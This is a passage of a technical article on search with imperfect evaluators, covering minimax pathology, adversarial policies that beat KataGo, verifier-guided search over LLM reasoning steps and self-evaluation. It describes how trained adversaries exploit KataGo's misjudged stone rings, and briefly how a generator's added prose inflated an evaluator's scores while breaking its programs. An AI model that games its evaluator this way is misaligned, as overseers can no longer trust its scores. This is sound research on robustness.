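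A small model shows how this happens. Every position is either a win or a loss for the player about to move, who has two moves. A position is a win if at least one move leaves the opponent in a losing position. Suppose each next position is a win for the opponent with probability $p$, independently of the other. The current position is then a win with probability $1-p^2$. For wins to be equally common at every level, $p$ must equal $1-p^2$, which gives $p = (\sqrt5-1)/2 \approx 0.618$.

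Now suppose the evaluator misjudges each of the next positions 5% of the time, again independently. The search labels the current position a win if the evaluator rates at least one of the next positions a loss for the opponent.

| True results for the opponent | Share of cases | The search is wrong if | Probability of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two wins | 38.2% | the evaluator misjudges either | 9.75% |
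| One win, one loss | 47.2% | it misjudges only the loss | 4.75% |
| Two losses | 14.6% | it misjudges both | 0.25% |

The weighted average error is about 6.0%, compared with 5% for evaluating the current position directly, so looking one move ahead makes the judgement worse. Most of the added error comes from the first row, in which a single mistake makes a lost position look won.

For small errors, one level of this search multiplies the error rate by about $2p$, or 1.24. Repeating the calculation, while tracking wins and losses separately, gives an error of 7.3% after two levels, 10.6% after four and 27% after ten. A program that ignored the position and always predicted a win would be wrong 38% of the time.

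These figures assume the evaluator is equally accurate at every depth. If it misjudged less than about 4.1% of positions one move later, looking ahead would help even in this game.

### Why real games mostly escape

Chess programs have generally become stronger by searching deeper, so real games must differ from this model in an important way. According to Nguyen and Ramanujan, Nau and colleagues brought together the competing explanations in 2010 and found that pathology is worst when neighbouring positions have unrelated results, the evaluator uses few distinct scores, and each position offers many moves.

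The similarity of neighbouring positions matters because it gives the search several estimates of nearly the same thing. Suppose, as an extreme case, that two positions with the same parent always have the same true result, and that wins and losses are equally common. If the evaluator still makes independent errors 5% of the time, the error is 5.0% after one level of search and 0.7% after two. After two levels, the search has examined four positions with the same result, so a single mistake cannot change the answer.

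No real game is like that, because players would have nothing to choose if every move led to the same result. The evaluator also tends to make similar errors on similar positions, so the actual benefit is smaller. Still, most moves change the position only a little, and a player who is far ahead usually stays ahead after any reasonable move. Nguyen and Ramanujan cite earlier models in which correlation between sibling positions was enough to eliminate minimax pathology.

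Fine-grained scores help because they can separate a clear advantage from a narrow one. An evaluator limited to "win" and "loss" gives both the same label, and one wrong label can reverse the result. On a finer scale, a modest error is most likely to change the order of moves that are close in value, where choosing the wrong one does less harm.

Every additional move gives the search another chance to select an error. If all of a player's moves lose, the two-move search wrongly finds a win 9.75% of the time. With ten moves, this rises to 40%. The same mechanism harms best-of-N. Low branching can't explain why search avoids this problem in Go, because the first player has 361 points to choose from. AlphaGo Zero's policy concentrates the search on a few moves, although its search rule uses averages instead of a strict maximum.

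Nau and colleagues also found exceptions among real games. Certain sub-games of chess and variants of Kalah, a board game played by moving seeds between pits, could show the pathology.

### The same pathology in Monte Carlo tree search

A search that averages position values can fail even when its evaluator makes no errors, because the average value of the positions after a move isn't the move's value under good play. A move that allows one crushing reply and twenty harmless ones has a good average. That average reflects the danger only after the search concentrates its visits on the crushing reply.

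Nguyen and Ramanujan demonstrated the problem in artificial, computer-generated games. In a position that the player to move can win, one move always preserves the win. Each other move loses it with probability $\gamma$, which they call the critical rate. When $\gamma = 1$, every such position has exactly one good move, and when $\gamma = 0$, no move is a mistake.

Take $\gamma = 1$ and two moves per position, and compare the subtrees that follow the good move and the bad one. Immediately after the move, the evaluations differ completely, since one position is won and the other lost. Deeper in the tree, the two sides alternate between having to find the only good move and being lost whatever they do, and the subtrees come to look alike:

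| Further moves ahead | Winning positions after the good move | After the bad move | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 100 points |
| 1 | 100% | 50% | 50 points |
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 25 points |
| 3 | 75% | 62.5% | 12.5 points |
| 4 | 37.5% | 31.25% | 6.25 points |

The difference halves with each level, to about 0.1 points after ten levels, and shrinks faster when each position has more moves. If the search explores evenly, the deepest positions dominate the average because there are so many of them. A noisy evaluator or a partly explored last level can easily hide a difference this small.

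They prove that search with $N$ visits will show the pathology at $\gamma = 1$, even with a perfect evaluator, if the exploration constant $c$ is at least $\sqrt{N^3/(2\log N)}$. This is an extreme setting. At 100 visits, $c$ must be at least about 330, although the evaluations lie between 0 and 1.

In their experiments, the effect appeared at much lower values. They generated 500 games for each combination of settings, most of them 50 moves deep, and gave the search between 10 and 100,000 visits. To make the evaluator realistic, they drew its scores from the distributions of the chess program Stockfish's scores for winning and losing positions. At $\gamma = 1$, more search led to worse choices for every exploration constant, number of moves per position and evaluator they tried. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the effect was strongest with many moves per position and more exploration. At $\gamma = 0.5$,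 it almost disappeared.

Minimax was also susceptible to pathology in these games, particularly at critical rates of 0.7 or more. The evaluator used a fine scale, so fine-grained scores aren't enough to prevent pathology. Monte Carlo search showed little pathology on the older board-splitting games, but memory limits kept those games small.

Using deep Stockfish searches in place of the unknown true results, Nguyen and Ramanujan estimated that the critical rate exceeds 0.9 in 40–50% of the chess positions they sampled. But their artificial games hold the rate constant, while in chess it varies during a game and clusters near 0 and 1 late in the game. Their experiments show that the pathology can occur in Monte Carlo search, but leave open whether it occurs in real games.

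### Adversarial policies against KataGo

A tournament rating measures performance against ordinary opponents, who may never reach the positions that the evaluator misjudges. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents to find such positions for KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, whose training and search resemble AlphaGo Zero's. The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see its weights. Each adversary played repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves.

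The first adversary exploited the rule that two passes end the game. It left a few stones in territory that KataGo seemed to control, and KataGo passed too early. The adversary then passed as well, and under the computer scoring rules KataGo got no points for the disputed area. This worked in 99.9% of games against the network without search. Look-ahead should be able to find this error, because two passes lead directly to a final score. When KataGo searched with eight visits per move, the adversary's win rate fell to 15%, although it rose back to 88% when the adversary simulated KataGo's search exactly. Wang and colleagues then prevented KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result, and this adversary lost all 1,000 games.

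They trained a second adversary against the protected program. It lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. This cyclic adversary used 600 visits per move while KataGo's search budget varied:

| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,048 |
| 4,096 | 95.7% | 1,052 |
| 1,000,000 | 82% | 50 |
| 10,000,000 | 72% | 50 |

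The first two rows are for the version protected against early passing. The others are for the ordinary version, which lost 97.3% of games at 4,096 visits. Search clearly helped, but ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, which is impractical. The last win rate comes from only 50 games, so it could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 84%.

Human amateurs could beat the adversary. Training it took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. Its success depended on a specific error in how KataGo evaluated ring-shaped groups. In a typical loss, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game, and it often switched to predicting a loss only one move before the capture.

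This looks like an extreme case of shared bias. Almost every position in the search tree contains the same endangered ring, so the network makes the same mistake about most of them, and averaging its evaluations doesn't remove the mistake. A line that reaches the capture would correct the estimate, because the rules remove the stones. But if the search finds such lines only when the capture is near, it may be too late to save the group. Wang and colleagues did find that more search made KataGo's evaluations of decisive positions more accurate.

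One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the strategy by studying the adversary's games. Without computer help, he won more than 90% of his games against a highly ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and once won after giving it a nine-stone handicap. The adversary also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs, without training against them. Separately trained evaluators therefore seem to share at least part of the weakness.

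### Attempts at defence

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the cyclic attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new version that used only 32 visits per move. But after further training against the improved networks, the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 visits and 17.5% at 100,000, though the latter figure comes from only 40 games.

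Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three kinds of defence. The first was KataGo's own programme of training on attack positions, which by then had run for longer and included more examples. For the second, they alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. For the third, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds its judgement from local patterns, with a vision transformer, a design that processes relationships across the whole board more directly. They then trained new adversaries against each defended program:

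| Defended program | New attack | Victim's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack positions, December 2023 | Tempts KataGo to give away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Attack positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Attack positions, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Cyclic, from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
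| Nine rounds of training | The same separate adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

Searching with eight times as many visits reduced the separately trained adversary's win rate from 81% to 4%. More search was much less reliable against the other adversaries, and its effect on one attack doesn't predict its effect on the next. The final adversary from the nine rounds used about a quarter of the computation spent on the program it attacked, and it still won 42% of games at more than 65,000 visits.

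Training against a known attack took little compute and usually worked. After the nine rounds, the defended program lost only a low single-digit percentage of games to the attacks it had been trained against. Most of the new attacks still involved a ring of stones, with changes to its size, its location or the stones inside it. A human player can handle these variations in much the same way, but the defended networks didn't generalise from one variation to another.

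The transformer result makes the convolutional design an unlikely cause, although the transformer program was weaker than KataGo and needed about 32,000 visits to reach the level of top human players. Tseng and colleagues suspect training by self-play instead. A program that plays only against copies of itself may learn a way of judging groups that works in those games but fails on rings. Searching during self-play might not expose the error, because both sides look ahead with the same evaluator and neither side's search favours moves towards a position that both misjudge.

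## Search over reasoning steps with a learned evaluator

Unlike a Go program, a language model that reasons in words usually has no exact result at the end of a line of reasoning to correct its evaluator. It also can't list every possible next step, so the search samples a handful, which may not include the one it needs. In beam search, one wrong early score can then remove every remaining path to the right answer.

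### What scoring unfinished solutions can gain

Best-of-N uses only final scores, whereas beam search and many tree searches also score unfinished solutions, which can stop a failed attempt early. Suppose a solution has ten steps, the generator writes a good next step 95% of the time, and one bad step ruins the solution. A single attempt then succeeds 60% of the time. If the evaluator is right 90% of the time when it compares a correct finished solution with a wrong one, best-of-2 succeeds 79% of the time. Now suppose the search draws two candidates at every step and keeps the higher-scoring one, which takes the same amount of generated text. Its success depends on how often the evaluator prefers a good step to a bad one:

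| Evaluator's accuracy on steps | Success of step-by-step search |
|---|---|
| 90% | 89% |
| 78% | 79% |
| 70% | 73% |
| 50% | 60% |

If the evaluator is as accurate on steps as on finished solutions, using it to guide each step is clearly better than using it to choose among finished solutions, because a bad candidate wastes one step instead of a whole solution. The advantage disappears if the evaluator's accuracy on steps is below about 78%.

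Learned evaluators seem to be less reliable early in a solution. In *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025) found that the correlation between a process reward model's scores and the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and about 0.37 ten steps earlier. They take this as a sign that the model hasn't learned which steps deserve credit for success. But some decline is unavoidable. Even a perfect value function can't predict mistakes that the generator hasn't made yet, so its early scores would also correlate less with the outcome.

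### How a small bias accumulates

An evaluator can be almost right about every step and still distort the result. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a generator that writes strings of the letters a, b and c, choosing each letter with equal probability. A string is correct if it contains no c. The ideal search would sample from the generator's distribution restricted to correct strings, in which a and b are equally common.

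The true value of a partial string is the probability that the generator would finish it correctly. For a string of length $H$ with $h$ letters written and no c so far, this is $(2/3)^{H-h}$. If the search picks each letter with probability proportional to

$$\text{generator's probability} \times \text{value of the extended string}$$

and the values are exact, it produces the ideal distribution. Suppose instead that the evaluator overrates every partial string ending in a by 10%. The search then picks a with probability 1.1/2.1, or 52.4%, instead of 50%.

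Over 400 letters, the expected number of a's is 209.5 instead of 200. The standard deviation is 10, so the shift is about one standard deviation. The shift grows in proportion to the length, but the standard deviation grows only with the square root of the length. At 40,000 letters, the shift is about 9.5 standard deviations, and the actual and ideal distributions barely overlap.

Every string in this example is still correct, because the evaluator scores anything containing a c as zero. The bias changes which correct strings the search returns. It would lower accuracy only if the evaluator overrated steps that tend to lead to wrong answers.

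In a second example, the evaluator scores a partial answer exactly right up to the latest step, which it ignores. A search that only moves forward gets no help from this evaluator, because all the candidates for the next step have the same score. By the time the score reflects a step, the search can no longer change it. Something similar happens in a proof if a bad substitution looks harmless until the next line.

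### VGB, a search that can take steps back

Rohatgi and colleagues' algorithm, VGB, deals with both problems by sometimes deleting a step. It works as follows:

1. Start with an empty answer.
2. Give each possible next step a weight equal to the generator's probability of writing it times the estimated value of the answer with that step added. Give the option of deleting the last step a weight equal to the estimated value of the current answer.
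3. With probability one half, do nothing. Otherwise, choose a move at random in proportion to the weights.
4. Repeat for a fixed number of moves. If the walk ends on an unfinished answer, run it again.

For finished answers, the algorithm uses an exact check in place of the estimate if one is available. In the middle of a string from the biased example, and leaving out the pauses, the probabilities of the next move are:

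| Last letter | Delete it | Add a | Add b |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 51.2% | 25.6% | 23.3% |
| b | 48.8% | 26.8% | 24.4% |

The walk still adds *a* too often, but it also deletes *a* more often than *b*, and the two effects cancel. Other errors in the intermediate estimates cancel too. In the long run, the walk visits each partial or finished answer in proportion to the total weight of its connections to its neighbours in the tree. A finished answer has only one connection, to the answer with its last step removed, and the weight of that connection is the generator's probability of the whole answer times the final check. Errors in the intermediate estimates therefore affect how long the walk takes, but not how often it visits one finished answer compared with another.

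The main theorem assumes that the final check is exact and that the estimate for every partial answer is within a factor of $1+\varepsilon$ of the true value. After on the order of $H^2(1+\varepsilon)^4$ moves, ignoring logarithmic factors, the distribution of the finished answers that VGB returns is as close as desired to the ideal one. VGB can therefore be much more reliable than the estimates that guide it, but that reliability comes from the exact check.

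With exact values, the walk is as likely to delete a step as to add one, so it wanders instead of heading for the end. Reaching the end of an $H$-step answer therefore takes on the order of $H^2$ moves, which is 160,000 for 400 steps. The walk also spends only about $1/H$ of its time on finished answers, which raises the total to order $H^3$, although a small modification brings it back to $H^2$. Sampling whole strings until one passes the check would take far longer in the letter example, at about $10^{70}$ attempts.

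The assumption about the estimates is also demanding. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a partial answer that has one chance in 1,000 of succeeding needs an estimate between about 0.0009 and 0.0011. A second theorem doesn't require the exact check and limits only the average ratio between estimate and true value, in both directions, over partial answers that the ideal search would produce. Its guarantee is much weaker. For 100 steps and an average ratio within 10%, it implies that VGB gives 90% of the ideal search's output at least 1/58,000 of the ideal probability. This is still useful in theory because the factor grows less than exponentially with the length of the answer, and best-of-N can then choose among VGB's outputs.

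Rohatgi and colleagues prove that several more natural assumptions, including a small average ratio on the generator's ordinary answers, are not enough for any efficient algorithm to succeed. Developers usually train value functions by minimising squared error on such answers. It is an open question whether this training ever produces estimates good enough for the theorems to apply.

In tests with trained value functions, VGB stayed closer to the ideal distribution than forward-only sampling on the letter task, and its advantage grew with length. It also found correct answers faster on a task designed to make some positions much harder to evaluate than others. With a small language model trained on balanced brackets, no tested setting of methods that select blocks of text by score beat VGB on both accuracy and variety at a similar number of generator calls.

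The results with an ordinary pretrained model are more modest. Rohatgi and colleagues had Qwen-2.5-0.5B write test cases for a Python function and compared the lengths of the correct ones with the ideal distribution. The error was 69.8 for VGB (standard error about 8) and 92.2 for forward-only sampling (standard error about 7). The two methods used similar types of object and produced similar shares of distinct test cases. These tasks measure whether a search returns a representative set of correct answers, which matters less for a mathematics problem with one answer. The researchers also stopped the walk at its first finished answer, which saves time, but the theorems don't cover this change.

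### How accurate the evaluator has to be

*When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?* (Chen, White and colleagues, 2024) set the accuracy of an evaluator directly. The generator, CodeLlama-13B, wrote database queries for two benchmarks, Spider and Bird, and Python programs for GSM8K word problems. A simulated evaluator compared each program's result with the known answer to get a true score $s$ between 0 and 1. It returned $s$ with probability equal to the chosen accuracy, and $1-s$ otherwise.

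"When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning? It Depends on the Discriminator" compared best-of-5 with a tree search that built programs one query clause or one line of Python at a time. When the evaluator's accuracy was set to 80% or below, tree search did worse than best-of-5 on all three benchmarks. At 90%, tree search improved sharply and began to overtake best-of-5. A third method, which repeatedly revised a finished program, usually did no better than best-of-5 until the evaluator was perfect. Tree search was also at least 10 to 20 times slower than the other two methods.

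The way this tree search scores steps helps explain the 90% figure. The search had the generator complete each partial program, scored the completed programs, and gave each step the highest score. Suppose a hopeless step gets five completions, all wrong. An evaluator with 80% accuracy gives at least one of them a perfect score 67% of the time, and one with 90% accuracy does so 41% of the time. If the search averaged the five scores instead, the hopeless step would score above one half only 6% of the time at 80% accuracy and 1% at 90%. Averaging would help less with a real evaluator, because its errors are not independent like the simulated ones.

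The evaluator accuracy needed also depends on the generator. In the ten-step example, where the generator writes a good step 95% of the time, guiding each step matched best-of-2 when the evaluator judged about 78% of steps correctly. If the generator writes a good step only 80% of the time and nothing else changes, the break-even accuracy falls to about 64%. Best-of-2 does worse in that case because finished solutions are rarely correct, so catching mistakes early helps more.

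Chen and colleagues also tested real evaluators. They asked a language model whether each program was correct and used the probability of "Yes" as the score. CodeLlama-13B was poor at this, and in half of 50 mistakes they examined on Bird, it had preferred a query that didn't even run. They improved the evaluators by giving a score of zero to any program that failed to run and by showing the model the results of those that did. On Spider, where the generator's most likely program was right 62.3% of the time, the results were:

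| Evaluator | Accuracy on pairs | Best-of-5 | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-13B | 58.2% | 57.5% | 55.5% |
| CodeLlama-13B with feedback | 83.6% | 65.5% | 62.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 67.0% | 58.3% | 56.2% |
| GPT-3.5 with feedback | 90.0% | 67.0% | 66.0% |
| Fine-tuned CodeLlama-13B with feedback | 88.5% | 70.3% | 67.5% |
| Simulated, perfect | 100% | 71.0% | 76.2% |

Running the programs improved the results far more than changing the search method did. Accuracy on pairs rose by up to 30.2 percentage points on Bird, but by at most 8.4 on GSM8K, where a wrong program usually runs without trouble. When CodeLlama-13B revised its own GSM8K programs and judged the revisions without running them, accuracy fell to 10.2%, compared with 39.7% for best-of-5, because the generator added prose explanations that raised the evaluator's score but stopped the programs from running. Checking whether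 the programs ran brought accuracy back up to 42.2%.

The 90% figure therefore seems specific to one simulation. Reaching it isn't sufficient, because GPT-3.5 with feedback reached 90.0% on Spider and tree search still did slightly worse. The fine-tuned evaluator was less accurate on pairs than GPT-3.5 but gave better results with both methods, so pairwise accuracy doesn't rank the evaluators correctly for search. The experiment also gives no evidence that 90% is necessary for a search with a different backup rule, a different generator or longer solutions.

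### Losing every good path

Guiding each step with an imperfect evaluator can help with less computation but hurt with more. Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared beam search with repeated sampling on GSM8K and MATH, using Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B as generators. They measured coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct finished solution, and gave both methods the same number of finished solutions. Beam search chose from eight candidate steps for every path it kept, so it generated much more text.

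With one finished solution, beam search was well ahead. With 32, it was behind in every setting. The table shows its lead in percentage points on MATH problems with DeepSeekMath and a value function as the evaluator:

| Difficulty | Lead with 1 solution | Lead with 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1, easiest | +11.6 | −3.1 |
| Level 2 | +23.0 | −6.0 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 |
| Level 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 |
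| Level 5, hardest | +7.0 | −23.9 |
| Level 5, with no Level 5 problems in training | +1.2 | −32.8 |

To find out why, Yu and colleagues completed each partial solution up to 16 times and called it valid if any completion reached the right answer. In 77% to 89% of the failed searches guided by the value function, the search found valid partial solutions at some step and then discarded all of them. In the rest, the generator produced no valid path to choose from. Generating more candidates at each step while keeping the same number of paths didn't help and sometimes lowered coverage. As with best-of-N, a larger pool contains more overrated steps as well as more good ones.

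Repeated sampling keeps every solution, so wrong scores can't lower its coverage. Coverage is therefore a harsh measure for beam search, which discards partial solutions based on their scores. A system that has to return one answer must choose among its finished solutions, and that choice may be easier with a method that has lower coverage. Comparing methods by coverage is most relevant where an external check, such as a proof checker, can identify the correct solution.

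Yu and colleagues then tried relying less on the evaluator. They picked eight of 64 partial solutions by soft selection instead of keeping the eight with the highest scores. At the softest setting, a partial solution that scored 1 was only about 10% more likely to be kept than one that scored 0. This almost random selection kept at least one valid partial solution more often than the evaluator's ranking did, by 6.1 points on MATH and by 11.2 points on the hardest problems when those were excluded from training. Random choices are probably more varied, which helps when only one valid partial solution has to be kept.

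They also completed each partial solution once and had the evaluator score the finished version instead, which improved selection by 1.7 to 6.0 points. A single completion is a noisy measure of a partial solution's quality, so the improvement is fairly direct evidence that this evaluator judges finished solutions better than unfinished ones.

### Best-of-8 against tree search on 23 benchmarks

Cinquin and colleagues tested whether tree search produces better final answers than best-of-N. They used Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct as the generator and its companion process reward model as the evaluator, on 23 benchmarks ranging from primary-school arithmetic to olympiad problems.

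| Method | Mean accuracy | Tokens generated |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8, by score at the last step | 72.7% | 82 million |
| Best of 6 candidates at each step | 71.6% | 56 million |
| Best of 20 candidates at each step | 71.2% | 187 million |
| Beam search, 4 paths | 71.9% | 210 million |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2% | 894 million |
| Best-first search | 46.0% | 652 million |

At least one of the eight solutions was correct 79.8% of the time, so there was room for a better choice, but none of the tree searches took advantage of it. Best-first search, which always extends the highest-scoring partial solution anywhere in the tree, reached a finished answer only about half the time.

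The average for Monte Carlo tree search depends heavily on one benchmark of science and engineering questions, where it scored 31.7% and best-of-8 scored 74.0%. Without that benchmark, tree search averages 73.0% and best-of-8 averages 72.6%. Tree search scored highest on six benchmarks, more than any other method. It scored only finished solutions with the evaluator and averaged those scores, which avoids the least reliable scores. But it generated 11 times as much text as best-of-8 for a result that was at most slightly better.

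The experiment also directly tests look-ahead. Picking the candidate the evaluator scores highest at each step is like playing Go by looking one move ahead. Monte Carlo and beam search look further, but their mean accuracy was not significantly different from the 71.6% that this simple rule achieved with six candidates. They did rank significantly higher on average across the benchmarks, so looking ahead may have helped a little. Increasing the number of candidates per step from six to 20 didn't help. These results come from one generator and one evaluator, and a better evaluator of unfinished solutions could change them.

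### Guiding steps without always taking the highest score

One way to get a better evaluator is to allow for mistakes that the generator later corrects. Many process reward models learn from solutions whose labels stop at the first error, and scoring a solution by the product of its step scores means that a low score can never be made up. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, train a model to estimate two probabilities for each step: $b_t$, that it breaks a valid line of reasoning, and $r_t$, that it repairs an invalid one. The probability that the reasoning is valid after step $t$ is then

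$$p_t = p_{t-1}(1-b_t) + (1-p_{t-1})\,r_t$$

If a solution has a score of 0.9 and the next step has a 50% chance of breaking it, the score falls to 0.45. If the step after that has an 80% chance of repairing any error and no chance of adding one, the score rises to 0.89. A beam search benefits from the repair only if it kept the solution while its score was low.

Gan and colleagues report an average improvement in beam search of 5.6% over the Qwen process reward model. This compares two evaluators within beam search, so it doesn't establish that beam search beats best-of-N. The evaluators also differ in their base models and training data.

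Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, report a clearer gain for step guidance over judging only finished solutions. They use two scores for each proposed step. $V$ estimates whether the step is correct, and $Q$ estimates whether the solution will end in the right answer, which makes it a value function. To train $Q$, they completed each partial solution ten times and recorded how often the completions succeeded. The generator proposes one step at a time, and the search accepts it with probability

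$$(V \times Q)^{\alpha}$$

where $\alpha$ sets how strictly to follow the evaluators. With $\alpha = 10$, the search accepts a step 82% of the time if both scores are 0.99, and 12% of the time if both are 0.9. After five rejections, it picks one of the rejected steps at random, favouring those with higher scores. It builds five solutions independently in this way and returns the most common final answer.

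They tested this on two sets of mathematics problems and on science, common-sense and logic questions. The generator was Qwen2.5 Math 1.5B, and both evaluators came from the 7-billion-parameter process reward model that Cinquin and colleagues used.

| Method | MATH | Average of five benchmarks | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single sample | 70.6% | 47.9% | 587 |
| Beam search by $V$ | 77.4% | 46.0% | 19,837 |
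| Beam search by $Q$ | 80.1% | 58.7% | 12,337 |
| Beam search by $Q$, then majority vote | 79.0% | 60.7% | 12,639 |
| 25 finished solutions, votes weighted by $V$ | 80.5% | 59.4% | 14,791 |
| Verifier-guided self-consistency, $\alpha = 10$ | 81.1% | 63.1% | 15,179 |

On MATH, the lead over weighted voting is too small to distinguish from chance. MATH is the benchmark closest to the evaluators' training data and the one where weighted voting already works best. Most of the average gain comes from the other subjects, including an 8-point lead on only 100 logic questions. At the least strict setting, $\alpha = 1$, the average was 59.5%, no better than weighted voting, but all three stricter settings beat every other method in the comparison.

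Several differences from ordinary beam search probably contribute. Scoring steps by future success instead of correctness raised beam search from 46.0% to 58.7% on its own. A correct step may only restate the problem, so a search that rewards correctness can fill up with such steps. The five solutions also develop independently, so an overrated step in one can't crowd out the others. On smaller samples of olympiad and science questions, beam search got worse as its budget grew, while verifier-guided self-consistency stayed among the best methods at nearly every budget.

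Fadeeva and colleagues prove that, if the scores are exact, the accept-or-reject rule samples exactly from the intended distribution whenever it accepts a step. In practice, the rule ran out of proposals at 46% of steps with $\alpha = 1$, and more often at stricter settings, so the experiments are better evidence for the method than the theorem is.

They also ran the search with $V$ alone, so we can compare three ways of using the same evaluator. Keeping the highest-scoring steps in a beam search gave an average accuracy of 46.0%, lower than that of a single sample. Weighting the votes of 25 finished solutions gave 59.4%, and accepting steps at random according to their scores gave 61.8%. A single threshold for the evaluator's accuracy can't explain these differences, because its accuracy on any given set of steps is the same in all three cases.

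## Models judging their own answers

When one model both writes and judges the answers, search can help only if the model's judgements distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. It isn't obvious how they could, because both tasks use the same weights, and a model that can recognise a mistake would seem able to avoid it.

### How the same weights can judge better than they write

Checking an answer can be easier than finding it. Factorising 8,051 takes trial and error, but checking that 83 × 97 equals 8,051 takes one multiplication. A model that multiplies reliably and factorises badly can therefore reject most of its own wrong factorisations.

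Judging also uses more computation. A language model writes a solution in order, so it commits to a method before the result is available. As a judge, it can read the whole solution and write several pages about one doubtful step. But the generator could have used that extra computation to think for longer, so a fair test of self-evaluation gives both approaches the same total computation.

A third route, which Audrey Huang, Adam Block and colleagues named *sharpening* in 2024, uses selection to concentrate the output on answers the model already favours, and requires no ability to check them. Their version scores each answer by the probability the model assigns to its text, but majority voting has a similar effect on final answers. Suppose a model answers a question with 12 in 40% of samples, 14 in 35% and 16 in 25%. With enough samples, the vote almost always returns 12, so accuracy on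 this question rises from 40% to nearly 100% if 12 is correct, but falls from 35% to nearly zero if 14 is correct.

Over a whole benchmark, sharpening helps if the model's most common answer is right more often than its average sample. In Iyengar's MATH results, majority voting raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's accuracy from 27% to about 43% without any evaluator. Where voting is possible, a self-judging system should therefore beat majority voting before its gains are credited to its judgement.

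None of these routes supplies a fact that the model lacks. The result can depend on the true answer only through the question and what the model learned in training. A model that never learned the winning numbers of an old lottery can't find them by judging a million guesses. But a model can still work out consequences of what it knows, which is why self-evaluation looks more promising for proofs than for trivia.

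### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how much a model's own judgements add. They define the generation-verification gap between a generator $f$ and an evaluator $g$ as

$$\text{gap}(f,g) = J\big(f[w(\hat u_g)]\big) - J(f)$$

where $J$ is the average true reward, $\hat u_g$ is the evaluator's score and $w$ turns that score into a weight. The expression $f[w(\hat u_g)]$ stands for the generator's output after multiplying each answer's probability by its weight and rescaling. In self-evaluation, $f$ and $g$ are the same model. If the weight is 1 for accepted answers and 0 for the rest, the gap is the accuracy of the accepted answers minus the accuracy of all of them.

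For a single question, the definition implies

$$\text{gap} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,u)}{\mathbb{E}[w]}$$

where $u$ is the true reward and both the covariance and the average run over the generator's own answers. The gap is positive exactly when weight and true reward rise together among those answers. How well the judge does on anyone else's answers doesn't enter the formula. For an accept-or-reject evaluator, it reduces to the earlier formula for the gain over the generator.

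Song and colleagues tested Qwen, Llama and Yi models that had only been pre-trained. Each model wrote 128 answers per question and judged every answer once. On grade-school and competition mathematics, nearly every method of judging failed to improve the smallest models' results, although these models solved some of the problems.

A model that already gets 99% of answers right can gain at most one percentage point, so Song and colleagues also calculate a relative gap by dividing each question's gain by the room left for improvement. The relative gap grew steadily with pre-training compute when the judge wrote out its reasoning before giving a score from 1 to 10. They conjecture that it grows linearly with the logarithm of compute. The absolute gap showed no similar trend. When they paired different models, a stronger judge widened the gap and a stronger generator narrowed it, because a stronger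 generator's mistakes are harder to detect. These effects oppose each other when a model that judges its own answers improves at both jobs.

The gap vanished on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, and on 4-by-4 sudoku it appeared only in the largest models. The table gives accuracy and the gap in percentage points for three sizes of Qwen-2:

| Parameters | Natural Questions, accuracy | Gap | Sudoku, accuracy | Gap |
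|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 13.9% | +0.04 | 0.6% | +0.04 |
| 7 billion | 29.1% | +0.79 | 2.1% | −0.07 |
| 72 billion | 41.5% | +0.28 | 8.8% | +16.99 |

Sudoku should suit self-checking well, since checking a grid only means comparing its rows, columns and blocks. The 72-billion-parameter model nearly tripled its accuracy, to about 26%, but the smaller models couldn't take advantage of the easy check. Song and colleagues suspect that most models had seen plenty of mathematics being checked during pre-training, but not sudoku. If so, having learned to check a type of problem matters more than how easy the check is in principle.

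### Recalling a fact and recognising it

*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) seems at first to contradict the result for factual questions. The researchers taught eight open models invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and tested them throughout training. The models learned to confirm a fact before they could recall it. Further training on unrelated facts then made recall collapse, while the ability to confirm the original facts declined more slowly.

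GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 showed a similar pattern in tests on share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The models could neither recall nor recognise a fact when their training data probably contained very little about the event. With more coverage they could recognise it, and with plenty they could recall it too. Extra reasoning effort didn't close the gap.

For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score 50% of the time, accepted the right score 80% of the time, and rejected an altered score 88% of the time. If it judged its own answers this well on every game, an acceptance would multiply the odds of an answer being right by 0.80/0.12, or about 6.7. Keeping only the answers it accepted would then raise accuracy from 50% to 87%.

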